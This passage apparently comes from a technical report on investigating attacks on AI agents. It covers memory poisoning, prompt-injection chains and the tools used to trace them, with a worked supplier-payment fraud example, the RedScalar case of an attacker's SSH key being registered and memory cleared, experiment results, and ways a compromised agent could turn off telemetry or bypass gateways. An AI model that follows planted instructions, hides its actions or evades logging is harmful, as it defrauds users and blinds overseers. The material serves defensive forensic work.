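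Standard formats for these events are at an early stage. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, lists memory operations among those that OpenTelemetry's conventions now cover. A draft contribution to OpenTelemetry by GitHub user nagkumar91, *feat: Add Mem0 memory operation instrumentation*, would create spans for Mem0, a widely used memory module. Searching and deleting would have their own spans, but adding an entry and updating one would both produce an "update_memory" span, so a reviewer would need another field to tell them apart.

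A complete read history doesn't prove that a memory influenced the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, separates links that software can log from links that someone has to infer. A harness can log that a step read a certain entry, but someone has to infer whether the step would have been different without it, using a re-run or similar test. If the memory store doesn't keep versions, the link between two versions of an entry also has to be inferred. The survey ranks the agent's own account as the weakest evidence, because a model may act on a memory it never mentions.

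### A worked example: one entry across two sessions

The following case is invented. A company's finance agent sorts supplier email and prepares payments, and all its users share one memory store.

1. On March 2, in session A, an employee asks the agent to go through the supplier mailbox. Tool call A3 returns an email that appears to come from a supplier, Harlow Paper, and gives a new bank account. The agent saves the account number as memory entry M41.
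2. On March 9, a maintenance job merges M41 with M17, an older note about Harlow's delivery contacts. The result is M60. The job then deletes M41 and M17.
3. On March 23, in session B, a different employee asks the agent to pay Harlow's latest invoice. The harness searches memory for Harlow's payment details, and M60 comes first. The agent calls the payment tool with the account number from M60. The employee sees the right supplier and the right amount, and approves.

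A week later, the real Harlow asks where its money is. The investigator starts with the payment call in session B and finds the account number in its arguments. The read event shows that M60 was in the context and contained the same number. M60's change event lists M41 and M17 as parents, and the saved text of M41 contains the number. M41's write event points to call A3 in session A, and the result of A3 is the fraudulent email.

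The investigator can then work forwards, using the write events to check whether the agent saved anything else from that email and the read events to find which other sessions retrieved M41 or M60. The agent may have paid the same account in any of those sessions.

| Missing field | What the investigator can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Entry ID and version on the read | Tell which entry the account number came from, or what the entry contained on March 23 |
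| Parents of the merged entry | Get past M60, whose recorded writer is a maintenance job |
| Text of deleted entries | Tell whether the number came from M41 or M17 |
| Session on the write | Find session A without searching every session from around March 2 |
| Source call on the write | Pick out the fraudulent email from all the others the agent read in session A |
| Reads by other sessions | Find other payments to the same account |

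This case is easier to investigate than many because the account number is distinctive and appears at every step. If a poisoned entry had only made the agent prefer one tool over another, no value in the tool call would match the entry. The investigator could still see from the same records that the agent had read the entry, but would have to test whether it affected the agent's choice.

### Snapshots and change logs

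The finance team needs a way to recover a past state of the store to see what the agent remembered on March 23. One method is to save a full copy, or snapshot, at regular intervals. This is simple, and an investigator can open the copy without special software. But a snapshot shows only the state at the time it was saved. Snapshots saved on the first of each month would not include M41, because the agent created it on March 2 and the maintenance job deleted it a week later.

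The alternative is an append-only log, where software can add events but can't alter old ones. To reconstruct the store at a given time, an investigator starts from an empty store or a known snapshot and applies each change in order up to that time. In this example, replaying the log up to March 8 would give a store with M41 and M17, while continuing to March 10 would give one with M60 instead.

A change log is also usually much smaller than a series of snapshots. Anthropic allows up to 2,000 memories of 100 kB each in a store, or 200 MB in total. Snapshots of a full store before each of 100 sessions would take 20 GB. If each session changed one memory of the maximum size, a log of the changes would take 10 MB.

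Replay works only if every writer logs the full text of every change. A single unlogged edit makes every later replayed state of that entry wrong. Occasional snapshots are still useful as a check. If the replayed state differs from the snapshot, either the log is incomplete or someone has changed the store directly. Snapshots also shorten the replay. Replaying the store doesn't reproduce old search results, which is another reason to log them when the search runs.

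In MemLineage's append-only design, deleting an entry adds a marker, called a tombstone, that names the entry and gives the reason for the deletion. The log keeps its original record of the entry, so an attacker can't quietly remove it. But Ouyang and Hou's log consists of hashes, so it can prove that M41 existed, but the team has to keep the text of M41 somewhere else.

In Anthropic's memory store, versions of a memory remain after someone deletes the memory, but not after someone deletes the store. There is no restore function. According to i-SCOOP, a technology publication, a developer rolls back a memory by writing the old text as a new change, which leaves the bad version in the history. Redacting a version removes its content, path, size and hash but keeps the record that a change took place. This is useful if an agent has saved a password, but an administrator who redacts a poisoned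 entry during cleanup also destroys evidence.

### How summaries lose their sources

Suppose the finance agent had reread M41 during a monthly review and written a new entry in its own words: "Harlow Paper changed banks in March." An ordinary log would list the agent as the author, and nothing in the text would show that the claim came from an outside email. After one or two more summaries, the stranger's claim would appear to be the agent's own knowledge.

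Ouyang and Hou call this laundering. An attacker can exploit it by planting material that the agent will later summarize into a malicious instruction, without having to get that instruction into memory word for word. They propose that every new entry keep references to its parents. When the agent retrieves entries and then writes a new one, MemLineage treats the retrieved entries as possible parents and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates its influence on the new entry.

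Trust then passes from parent to child. The scale runs from 0 for trusted material to 3 for external material, such as a web page. An entry c takes the worst score among its parents p whose weight w exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If M41 came from an external email and the link to its summary is strong, the summary also counts as external, and so does a summary of that summary. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the system checks the scores of the entries that led to it and can refuse the action.

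Whether the system can trace an entry to an external source depends on the weights. In one simulated schedule, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. At a threshold of 0.3, the system would trace the external origin through four summaries and lose it at the fifth. The rule treats an entry as trusted when no parent passes the threshold, so an attacker who could trick the model that assigns the weights into scoring every parent low would make the entry count as trusted. Giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1 avoids this but marks many harmless summaries as untrusted.

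The unfiltered list of parents is more useful in an investigation than the score, because an analyst can apply a stricter threshold later. Compaction summaries also need references to the messages they replaced.

Most of the evidence for MemLineage comes from a scripted test without a live model, in which it blocked all three attacks and a version with only signatures blocked one. On six banking tasks with a live model, in a setup that Ouyang and Hou deliberately made vulnerable, the attacks succeeded every time without lineage and never with it. These results show that the rule works when the parent links are correct, but provide much less evidence about how often a model would get the links right in a busy store.

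### What the 2026 experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They chose 36 tools from each framework and gave each tool a "safe" and a "risky" version. They planted an instruction in memory, cleared the conversation, and started a new session with a harmless task, so that only memory could carry the instruction over. They also ran the same tasks with clean memory and with a harmless stored preference.

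Neither control produced the unwanted behaviour. With the malicious entry, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials, and skipped or reordered steps of a required workflow in 52.8% to 69.4%. In a test over more than 30 rounds, the effect appeared every time without any further action by the attacker.

These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get elsewhere, because the planted instruction was written as a user preference and the agents' system prompt told them to follow stored preferences. Removing a sentence that let the agents put such preferences above the default guidelines made little difference, and success rates stayed at 94.4% or higher. The controls matter more to investigators because they tie the change in behaviour to the entry's content rather than to memory retrieval in general.

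In every trial, the user told the agent in conversation to use the safe tools, but it went back to the risky ones in later tasks because the entry was still in the memory store. A user who tells an agent to forget something may believe the problem is solved, but someone still has to find the entry and remove it.

Summarizing each interaction before storage reduced the success rate for planting instructions to between 61.1% and 63.9%, but every instruction that survived still worked. Keeping system rules and user preferences in separate stores, with an explicit order of priority, gave much less consistent results, with attack success ranging from 2.8% for Claude in LangChain to 100% for Gemini in LlamaIndex. This defence failed mainly because agents retrieved both the rule and the preference but followed the preference. A log entry showing that an agent read a safety rule is therefore not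 evidence that the agent followed it.

Zhang and colleagues' MemMorph experiments used less obvious memory entries, which read like ordinary technical notes and did not tell the agent to use a tool. The team planted three of these among 300 harmless entries and tested ten models on three benchmarks. The tasks offered a choice between a safe tool and a hazardous but legitimate one, such as a tool that diagnoses a server fault and one that shuts the server down. The agents chose the hazardous tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The main comparison covers five attacks but does not include a test with unpoisoned memory, so some of these choices may have been mistakes the agents would have made without an attack.

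To test persistence, the team planted the entries once and let the store grow to 2,000 harmless records. The attack still succeeded in 43.1% of tasks, well below the 100% that Xu and colleagues found, but their persistence test used an otherwise clean store, where no other entries competed with the planted one. The experiments also show why a read event alone can't establish what caused the agent's choice. An older attack in the comparison got its entries into the agent's context in 80% of tasks but changed the agent's choice far less often than MemMorph did.

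MemMorph also tested three detectors that inspect each entry before storage. The first rejects text that is unusually hard for a small language model to predict. The second is a classifier trained on harmful and safe prompts, none of them from the attacks in the test. The third asks GPT-4o-mini whether the entry looks manipulated. The team tuned all three to reject no more than 5% of harmless entries.

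| Detector at write time | Harmless entries rejected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.6% |
| Predictability filter | 4.7% | 65.8% |
| Trained classifier | 3.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini as auditor | 4.3% | 54.9% |

Even the best of these left the attack working in more than half of the tasks. At its false alarm rate of 4.3%, it would also reject about 13 of the 300 harmless entries, so a reviewer would see more false alarms than real ones even if it caught all three planted entries. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and a current model might do better. But the auditor receives only the text of the entry, and the planted text resembles a normal operational note. The source of the write could distinguish a note based on the company's own incident records from one that began in a stranger's message. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking provenance this way but did not test it.

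## Reconstructing an attack chain from the log

Suppose an administrator notices that the agent in the RedScalar run cleared its working memory, and wants to know why. The log contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning and every tool call with its result, but the download and upload that the user asked for are mixed in with the attacker's calls. The administrator has to pick out the attacker's calls, put them in order and find the content that caused them.

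### Working back from the last call

Yao and colleagues give the names of the four malicious calls but not the arguments passed to them, so this walk-through includes some assumptions about what a complete log would contain.

1. The last call, "clear_working_memory", takes no arguments. The tool record proves that it ran, and nothing in the user's request explains it. Only the reasoning the model wrote just before the call could connect it to an earlier step, for example a remark that the setup steps on the release page end with a memory reset.
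2. The call before that, "verify_github_account", may have used a verification code. If so, the same code should appear in one of the emails the agent had just fetched.
3. "get_received_emails" takes no arguments either. Its result shows where the code came from, but the investigator needs the reasoning record again to learn why the agent opened the mailbox.
4. "git_add_ssh_key" has the attacker's public key in its arguments. A search of earlier results should find the same key in the text of the release page.
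5. The call that retrieved the release page needs no further explanation, because the user named the site. The log entry with its result is the injection point.

The administrator began by investigating a cleared memory, which is probably the least harmful of the four actions. The trace leads to the key registration, so the administrator now knows to revoke the key and check the repository for changes.

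### Three kinds of link

Time order is the weakest evidence that two calls are linked. Every log records it, and it rules out later calls as causes of earlier ones, but neighbouring calls may belong to different tasks. For example, the agent may have uploaded the release just before it cleared its memory, even though the upload had nothing to do with the attack. When Yao and colleagues tested a version of AgentTracer that linked each call to the next one in time, the share of malicious calls it recovered fell from 90.32% to 58.54%.

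Explicit data flow is stronger evidence. It occurs when a value from one call's result, such as the attacker's key, reappears in the arguments of a later call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines these links with a graph whose nodes are the user's prompt and every tool call. For each argument of a call, the graph has an edge from every node that supplied part of the value. The graph also gives the length of the longest chain of untrusted retrievals behind a value. For the attacker's key, that length would be one, because the key came from the release page and the user supplied the page's address.

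In such a graph, a call's incoming edges come only through its arguments, so a call without arguments has none, even if the agent made it because of an explicit instruction on the release page. The email call could still have an outgoing edge to the account verification. The memory-clearing call would probably have no edges, so an investigator who started there and relied on data flow could not trace the attack any further.

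In the remaining kind of link, one step influences a later decision, but the two share no data. The page contained an instruction to clear the agent's memory, and the agent followed it, but no text from the page appears in the call. As with the influence of a memory entry, an investigator has to infer this link, either from the agent's stated reasons or by rerunning the agent without the page.

### Finding the text behind one call

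*Attribution methods* divide the context into pieces and give each a score for its contribution to one output. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes a piece C and measures how much less likely the output Y becomes:

score(C) = P(Y | full context) − P(Y | context without C)

This works poorly when two pieces could each have caused the output alone. If the RedScalar instruction appeared on both the release page and a linked page, removing either would leave the other in place, so both would score close to zero. Shapley values solve this by averaging a piece's contribution over every combination of the other pieces, but 20 pieces have more than a million combinations.

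*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It averages the weights of only the highest-scoring tokens in each piece of the context, because most tokens carry little information about influence. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context, so that pieces with the same effect compete less often. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with malicious instructions inserted, AttnTrace reached 0.95 for both precision and recall, compared with 0.80 for an earlier method, TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

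Attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model. For a closed model such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues propose running the analysis on an open model instead. The scores then measure what influenced the open model, which may differ from what influenced the closed one.

In the RedScalar run, attribution could identify the passage on the release page that led the agent to clear its memory. It would not identify the key registration, because each analysis explains only one output. The investigator could repeat the analysis for every call in the log, but this would produce a separate list of influential passages for each call, and the investigator would still have to work out which calls were part of the attack.

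*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of finding exactly where the injected text begins and ends within a page that the investigator already knows is hostile. The method splits the page into segments wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next, then uses a detector to find the segments that contain instructions. Because an instruction may extend over several segments, the method adds segments one at a time until the detector flags the combined text, removes the last one added, and starts again with the rest. Finally, it checks the text after each flagged segment for anything that doesn't fit with the rest of the page, since attackers often follow an instruction with data for it, such as a key. An administrator could then delete the attacker's passage from a shared document and keep everything else. Wang and colleagues point out that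 the method would not work on planted false facts, which contain no instruction to detect.

*Counterfactual methods* test whether the suspicious call would still have happened if part of the context had been different. They can show influence without shared data, but they return more than the attacker's text because, as Yao and colleagues note, legitimate operations and their results can also affect the final call. For example, if the repository had refused the upload, the agent might have stopped before it cleared its memory, so the upload's result would look like a cause. *ARGUS* (2026) instead checks whether each action that changes something has a complete chain of harmless causes.

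### Following information through the model's own words

Data-flow tracing in ordinary software follows a value from one variable to the next. An agent may summarize, translate or reword what it reads, so the text that reaches a tool may share no phrase with its source. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, extend data-flow tracing to cover this with a tool called NeuroTaint. (This is a different team from the one behind the GPT-Researcher case.)

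An operator first lists the *sources*, tools that may return hostile text, and the *sinks*, tools that can do harm. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint collects the source texts that could have reached it, including texts that passed through memory in an earlier session. It then compares each one with the call's arguments in up to four ways:

- It looks for a random marker that it attached to the source text when the agent read it.
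- It measures the longest sequence of text that the two have in common, as a share of the shorter one. The threshold is low, at 0.15, because arguments tend to be short.
- It converts both texts into embeddings and measures how close they are in meaning, with a threshold of 0.60.
- It splits a long page into chunks and compares each one, because a single hostile paragraph hardly changes the meaning of a whole page.

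The marker has to be in place before the attack, since NeuroTaint adds it to what the agent reads. An investigator with an ordinary log can use only the other three.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tries a counterfactual test. It gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, the original and one in which a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" replaces the source text. It then asks whether the agent would still have made the call. For the RedScalar run, a "no" would connect the release page to the cleared memory even though the call has no arguments. But the answer is only the model's prediction, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. Rerunning the agent with the altered history would test this more directly, though the result might vary from run to run.

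Cai, Tang and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from a source was meant to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on whether a path exists between a source tool and a sink tool, found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. In the 40 scenarios that needed the counterfactual test, NeuroTaint found 37 flows. It mostly missed flows where the agent had reworded the text several times. Most of its false alarms came from sinks that covered the same topic as the source or repeated information the model could have produced without the source.

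The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4.1 mini. When it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, partly because stronger models sometimes ignored the planted text. The benchmark counted those scenarios as misses even though there was no flow to find.

TaintBench tests whether information from a source reached or influenced a sink. An investigator also needs to know the steps in between, and NeuroTaint did much worse when Yao and colleagues tested it on reconstructing them. It returned few harmless calls, but it recovered only 47.97% of the malicious ones and found the correct injection point in 40 of 100 attacks.

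### How AgentTracer rebuilds the chain

AgentTracer uses the user's request to group related calls. It assumes that an injected instruction gives the agent a second goal, and that the calls serving this goal will go beyond what the user authorized.

AgentTracer begins with the reported event, here the cleared memory, and searches the history for tool records with the same operation and target. It starts with the newest match and takes the part of the log between that record and the last user request before it, which Yao and colleagues call the *log segment*. If AgentTracer finds no attack in the segment, it moves on to the next older match.

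AgentTracer then removes failed calls from the segment, along with the reasoning behind them, and builds a graph. One node represents the user's request. The others represent resources that successful calls retrieved, created or changed, such as the release page or the new SSH key. It labels resources that came from outside. Each edge represents a call and runs from the resource that informed the agent's decision to the resource the call introduced.

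To find out what informed each decision, AgentTracer has a language model read the reasoning records. For each planned call, the model extracts a *decision relation*:

r = ⟨S, A, T⟩

S is the set of sources behind the decision, A is the intended operation and T is the set of expected targets. For the key registration, S would contain the release page, A would be registering a key, and T would contain the new key. AgentTracer adds edges for this relation only if it finds a matching successful call, so a plan the agent never carried out can't become a step in the attack. The relations also let AgentTracer connect calls that share no data. For example, if the agent wrote that it would clear its memory now that it had verified the account, the graph would have an edge from the verified account to the cleared memory.

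The next stage decides which edges go beyond the request. Users rarely spell out every step they are willing to allow, so AgentTracer combines the request with a knowledge base of 11 types of operation, such as reading a resource, deleting one or changing access rights. For each type, the knowledge base describes the effects it covers, the steps that may come before it, what the agent may do if something fails, the permitted targets and the conditions to check. AgentTracer turns the request into a set of authorized task steps and compares each decision with them in three ways:

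- The *action* check asks whether the operation is one the user requested or a permitted supporting step.
- The *target* check asks whether the operation affects only resources within the authorized scope.
- The *constraint* check covers conditions such as amounts and required confirmations.

A decision is *aligned* if it fails none of these checks for at least one task step, and *misaligned* otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarize a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. Finding and opening the file would pass as supporting steps. Deleting the file would fail the action check, sending the summary to a different address would fail the target check, and sending it when the total was $900,000 would fail the constraint check.

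A user can also authorize a document to fill in missing details. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks. If the user asks it to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may supply the steps. This rule is reasonable, but AgentTracer might then treat the harmful step in the DNS case as authorized because it came from the runbook.

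Finally, AgentTracer starts at the resource affected by the reported event and follows misaligned edges backwards until there are no more. In the RedScalar run, it should stop at the release page, because the user authorized the call that retrieved the page. Since the page came from outside, AgentTracer would report an injection, with the page's log entry as the injection point and the calls along the path as the attack chain. If the path ended at a resource that did not come from outside, AgentTracer would not report an injection, because the agent might have made a mistake.

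The result depends on how the agent explained itself. If its reasoning had cited only the release page for each of the four calls, and not the results of earlier calls, all four edges would start at the page. The path back from the cleared memory would then contain only one call. AgentTracer would find the correct injection point but miss the key registration.

A wrong label in the middle of the chain could be worse. If AgentTracer accepted the email call as a supporting step, the backward path would stop at the emails. Because the emails also came from outside, AgentTracer would report the mailbox as the source of the attack.

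### How Yao and colleagues measured the results

The evaluation uses four measures. *Detection rate* is the share of attacks that AgentTracer recognizes as injections. *Injection-point accuracy* is the share for which it finds the exact log line where the hostile content entered. The other two compare K, the set of calls in the recovered chain, with K*, the set of calls that the researchers marked as malicious:

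coverage = |K ∩ K*| / |K*|

precision = |K ∩ K*| / |K|

Suppose a tool returned three calls for the RedScalar run: the key registration, the cleared memory and the legitimate upload. Its coverage would be 50%, because it found two of the four malicious calls. Its precision would be 67%, because two of the three calls it returned were malicious. Both measures compare sets, so a tool could list the right calls in the wrong order and still score 100%.

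The researchers created attack logs from two existing benchmarks. AgentDyn covers everyday tasks, code hosting and shopping, and its attack chains have one to eight calls. InjecAgent includes finance, device control and cloud storage. The researchers sampled 300 logs from each and hid them among five months of normal Codex logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

| Dataset | Detection rate | Injection-point accuracy | Path coverage | Path precision |
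|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 98.67% | 93.33% | 89.24% | 91.11% |
| InjecAgent | 96.00% | 95.00% | 91.25% | 96.00% |
| Average | 97.34% | 94.17% | 90.25% | 93.56% |

AgentTracer gave the wrong injection point, or none, in 35 of the 600 attacks. Yao and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the language model misreading the reasoning records, to different names for the same resource, and to agents departing from the user's request in ways unrelated to the attack.

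Normal calls outnumbered the calls in any one attack by about 3,000 to 1, but the test was easier than this ratio suggests. AgentTracer starts from a suspicious event it is given and usually has to sort through only the calls that followed one request. A version that had a language model search the full history instead was almost as accurate but took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens.

The team compared its method with others on a sample of 100 attacks. Codex and OpenClaw, both general-purpose agents, read the log and looked for the attack. Agent-BOM represents an agent's execution as a single graph, AgentArmor applies program analysis to the agent's trace, and AuthGraph compares a graph of where data came from with a graph of what the user authorized.

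| Method | Detection rate | Injection-point accuracy | Path coverage | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46.22% | 50.98% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 44.80% | 50.20% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 50.92% | 45.89% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 47.97% | 91.40% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88.28% | 75.41% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94.10% | 53.62% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80.28% | 66.79% |
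| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88.07% | 93.18% |

Most methods could detect that an attack had occurred, but their ability to find its source varied much more. AgentArmor recovered more of the malicious calls than AgentTracer, but almost half of the calls it returned were harmless. AgentArmor might still suit an investigator who would rather discard harmless calls by hand than miss a malicious one.

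The comparison probably favours AgentTracer somewhat, because its designers ran the tests and had to rebuild some of the other tools from published descriptions. In addition, ARGUS and AuthGraph were designed to stop attacks rather than to reconstruct them.

AgentTracer needs the structured list of authorized steps to locate the injection point accurately. In a test where a language model instead judged each edge directly against the user's request, accuracy fell from 91% to 64%.

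### False alarms on clean logs

Yao and colleagues also ran the alignment checks on 100 logs without an attack. These contained 394 edges, and AgentTracer marked 38 as misaligned. The team reviewed the 38 manually and judged that the agent really had departed from the request in 25 of them. Excluding those 25 left 13 false alarms among 369 legitimate edges, or 3.52%. An investigator would have seen all 38, nearly 10% of the edges.

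The team did not run the backward trace on these logs, so the paper doesn't measure how often AgentTracer would report a harmless document as an injection. This could happen when an agent makes a mistake just after reading a web page and cites the page in its reasoning. The misaligned path would then end at an outside resource, and AgentTracer would report an injection. The investigator should therefore read the text at the reported injection point and check whether it contains an instruction to do what the agent did.

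### What AgentTracer takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the log contains readable reasoning, which many teams will have only in summary or not at all. As a guide to what happens without reasoning, Yao and colleagues point to the time-order test, in which injection-point accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. Readable reasoning may also be inaccurate. Matching a decision relation to a successful call proves that the agent acted, but not that it acted for the reason it gave. A hostile page could tell the agent to describe the key registration as a routine part of the upload, which might lead the language model to treat the step as authorized.

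AgentTracer also assumes that the attacker could not alter the log. The RedScalar attacker cleared only the agent's working memory, but an agent with write access to its own log could have removed the evidence too.

All the test logs came from successful attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well AgentTracer handles attempts that the agent or harness stopped partway. By design, it ignores attacks that lead to no tool calls. It also drops failed calls before it builds the graph, so if the harness had blocked the key registration but allowed the other three calls, the reconstructed chain would omit the clearest evidence of what the attacker wanted.

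A more practical problem is that the log segment starts at the last user request before the suspicious event. Suppose the agent had read the release page, asked the user whether to continue, and cleared its memory after the user said yes. If AgentTracer treated that "yes" as a new request, the segment would begin after the page had entered the context. The same problem arises when an attack crosses sessions through memory. Yao and colleagues suggest connecting the two sessions' graphs through the stored item, and they found the correct injection point in more than 85% of 45 such cases. They consider this sample too small to generalize from.

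AgentTracer records only what the agent did through its tools. If the release page had led the agent to run a script, the script could have changed files without any further tool calls. Tracing those changes requires operating system records. Tools such as *Minos* (2026) search backwards through graphs of processes and files built from these records.

### From the log to the source code

Some agent applications do not keep a log detailed enough for AgentTracer. In the GPT-Researcher case, the log pointed to the knowledge base but not to the code that loaded the poisoned document. Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that supplies the missing detail by combining the log with the application's source code.

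The researchers first listed every call in GPT-Researcher's code that could bring in outside content, and found 1,895. They then matched phrases in the log to the statements that print them and ruled out code that could not have led to those statements, which left 1,518 candidates. Names such as "load" don't show whether a function reads a web page or a knowledge base, so checking the candidates by hand would have taken hours.

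Origin follows data through the program, starting from the result of each of these calls. It also sorts the program's functions into four main groups, which Cai and colleagues call *regions*: receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, and assembling prompts. For this sorting, developers must label the functions that directly access an information source, which made up 2.4% to 8.9% of functions in the applications tested. Rules then extend the labels to other functions along the paths that data can take.

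An investigator can then search by what the code does. In the GPT-Researcher case, the investigator first searched for paths on which stored information reached a prompt and the prompt affected an action. This query returned 135 functions, including eight that recall stored information. The harm was a false statement in a PDF report, so the investigator looked for action functions with "write" in their names and chose the one that creates PDFs. Three of the eight recall functions looked relevant, one for reading local files, one for cloud files and one for data already in memory. The investigator chose the local file loader because the user had said that the knowledge base was local. A second query for paths between this loader and the PDF writer returned four. One matched the incident, which let the investigator identify a single call as the entry point.

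The drop from 1,518 candidates to one came partly from the queries and partly from the investigator's judgment about names and the user's report. Origin also makes errors when grouping functions, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88 depending on the application.

Cai and colleagues used Origin to investigate eight attacks on five applications and found the correct entry point each time, with either two or four queries. After the first queries, the investigator had to consider only 6% to 36% of the data-flow graph. The team also gave three established code analysis tools, Joern, CodeQL and Pysa, the correct start and end of each path, but only one of the 24 attempts to confirm a path succeeded. The tools often lost track of data when the program chose a function at runtime, or wrote data to a file or database and read it back later.

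The researchers chose and investigated these incidents themselves. A separate study with four participants tested only the labelling of functions, so it is unclear how well an outside investigator would carry out the whole process. Source code shows only where data could have gone, so the investigator still needs the log to establish which path the program took during the attack.

Origin is designed for applications with a fixed workflow, where the code decides what happens next. It could handle SWE-agent, a coding agent in which a model chooses the tools, because the malicious GitHub issue entered before the model's loop began and the program applied the harmful patch after the loop ended. In the RedScalar run, the model chose to retrieve the page during the loop, and source code alone can't show which tool a model would choose. Origin also can't follow the path when a framework such as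 LangChain selects the function that runs a tool.

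## What application, network and kernel records each show

An attack chain rebuilt from the agent's log may stop where the agent runs a script. Kernel and network records continue past that point, because the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every process start and file access on the machine, and network equipment carries every connection that leaves it. But these records don't include the user's request, and without it an investigator often can't tell whether an action was harmful.

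### One command in three records

In a test that Zheng and colleagues ran on AgentSight, a user asks a coding agent to clone and build a C project. The project's README directs the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent follows the prompt, reads /etc/passwd (the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts) and sends it to a collection server, using a command that looks like part of the build. Suppose the command used curl, a common program for transferring data. The three layers might then contain these records, with invented details:

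| Layer | Record |
|---|---|
| Application | A call to the shell tool with a curl command that uploads /etc/passwd; the stated purpose "register build environment"; a result that reports success; and, earlier in the context, the page with the hidden prompt |
| Network | At 14:02:07, an encrypted connection from the laptop to 203.0.113.9, port 443; 5 kB sent, 1 kB received, 0.4 seconds |
| Kernel | The agent starts a shell; the shell starts curl; curl opens /etc/passwd and connects to 203.0.113.9 |

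The application record best explains the upload, because it includes both the page and the model's stated reason. It is also easy to evade. If the hidden prompt had instructed the agent to run a script from the repository, the tool call might contain only the script's name. The kernel record would barely change, since some process would still have to open the file and connect to the server.

An ordinary build also downloads packages over encrypted connections, so the network record shows little beyond an unfamiliar address. The kernel record is more specific, but a file open followed by a connection doesn't prove that the file's contents were sent. Most monitors log that a process read a file but not what it did with the data. In this case, curl's arguments name the file to upload, so it is fairly safe to infer that its contents were sent.

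The next table generalizes from this example, assuming that nobody has altered the records.

| Layer | What it proves | What it only suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The text the model received, the call it proposed and the call the harness ran | Why the model made the call; whether the tool did what it reported | What a script or child process did after it started |
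| Network | Two addresses exchanged a certain amount of data at a certain time | Which program was responsible; whether the data was sensitive | The content, the purpose and anything that stayed on the machine |
| Kernel | A process started, opened a file or contacted an address | Whether the file's contents went to that address; which model call led to it | The prompt, the user's request and the meaning of an encrypted message |

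None of these records proves what happened on a remote service. In the RedScalar attack, the legitimate upload and the new SSH key could both appear in the kernel and network records as encrypted requests to GitHub. The tool calls would distinguish them, but only GitHub could confirm the result. If the tool ran on someone else's MCP server, the company's machines might have no direct connection to GitHub.

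Network records alone also can't identify the program behind a connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector for unsanctioned agents on workstations. The detector relies partly on the DNS cache, a temporary list of addresses the machine has looked up. The tests scanned each machine within seconds of the agent starting, while the agent's entry was still in the cache. The paper describes this as a favourable case. Some agents start a new process for each command, and their connections may close after a few idle seconds, so a later scan could miss both the process and the connection.

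### Where to capture the application record

A security team can collect prompts and tool calls in several places. A compromised agent could interfere with collection more easily in some of these places than in others.

| Capture point | Coverage | Effort | Could a compromised agent affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the harness | Model calls, tool runs, approvals and sub-agents, but not what a shell command starts | Low if the framework has it built in; otherwise some work for each application | Yes, if it can change the harness's code or settings |
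| Hooks | The events for which the harness offers a hook | A script for each type of event, on every machine | Yes, if it can edit the scripts or their settings |
| Gateway | The model and tool calls that pass through it | A new address for each client, and controls against going around it | It could bypass the gateway or send false labels |
| Provider's export | What the provider receives or runs itself | Low, once the provider offers it | It could send the provider false tool results, but can't easily alter the stored copy |
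| Decrypted traffic on the host | Traffic that uses a monitored encryption library | Administrator access and the right probe for each program | Yes, with administrator access or by using a different library |

Code in the harness usually produces the most complete record of a turn. Cloudflare's *Tracing* documentation describes one span for the turn, with model calls, tool runs and approvals nested inside it. The approval spans fill a gap in OpenTelemetry's conventions. Think and Flue, two agent frameworks that Cloudflare supports, create these spans automatically, but an application that calls models directly through the AI SDK library needs a wrapper and has to supply the agent's identity with each call. Think leaves out messages and tool content by default, while Flue stores them, so two agents in the same company could leave very different evidence.

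The harness often runs on a machine that the agent can change. In Snowflake's guide *Add telemetry to your agent harness*, a settings file in the user's home directory turns on Claude Code's telemetry export. An agent with permission to edit that file could turn the export off for later sessions. Managing the settings centrally, as Niemi describes at Elastic, reduces this risk. Hooks have the same weakness, but they can stop a suspicious call as well as record it.

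A gateway keeps its record on another machine. Snowflake's, now in public preview, logs every model call and MCP tool call that passes through it, with the caller's identity and a status such as "completed" or "denied by policy". Snowflake claims that no client can opt out, but programs like those Datadog found can bypass the gateway unless the company using it blocks direct connections to model providers.

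Comparing telemetry with providers' bills is an easy way to check coverage. When Snowflake first did this, it couldn't attribute nearly half of the spending. Unattributed spending could come from agents that nobody is monitoring.

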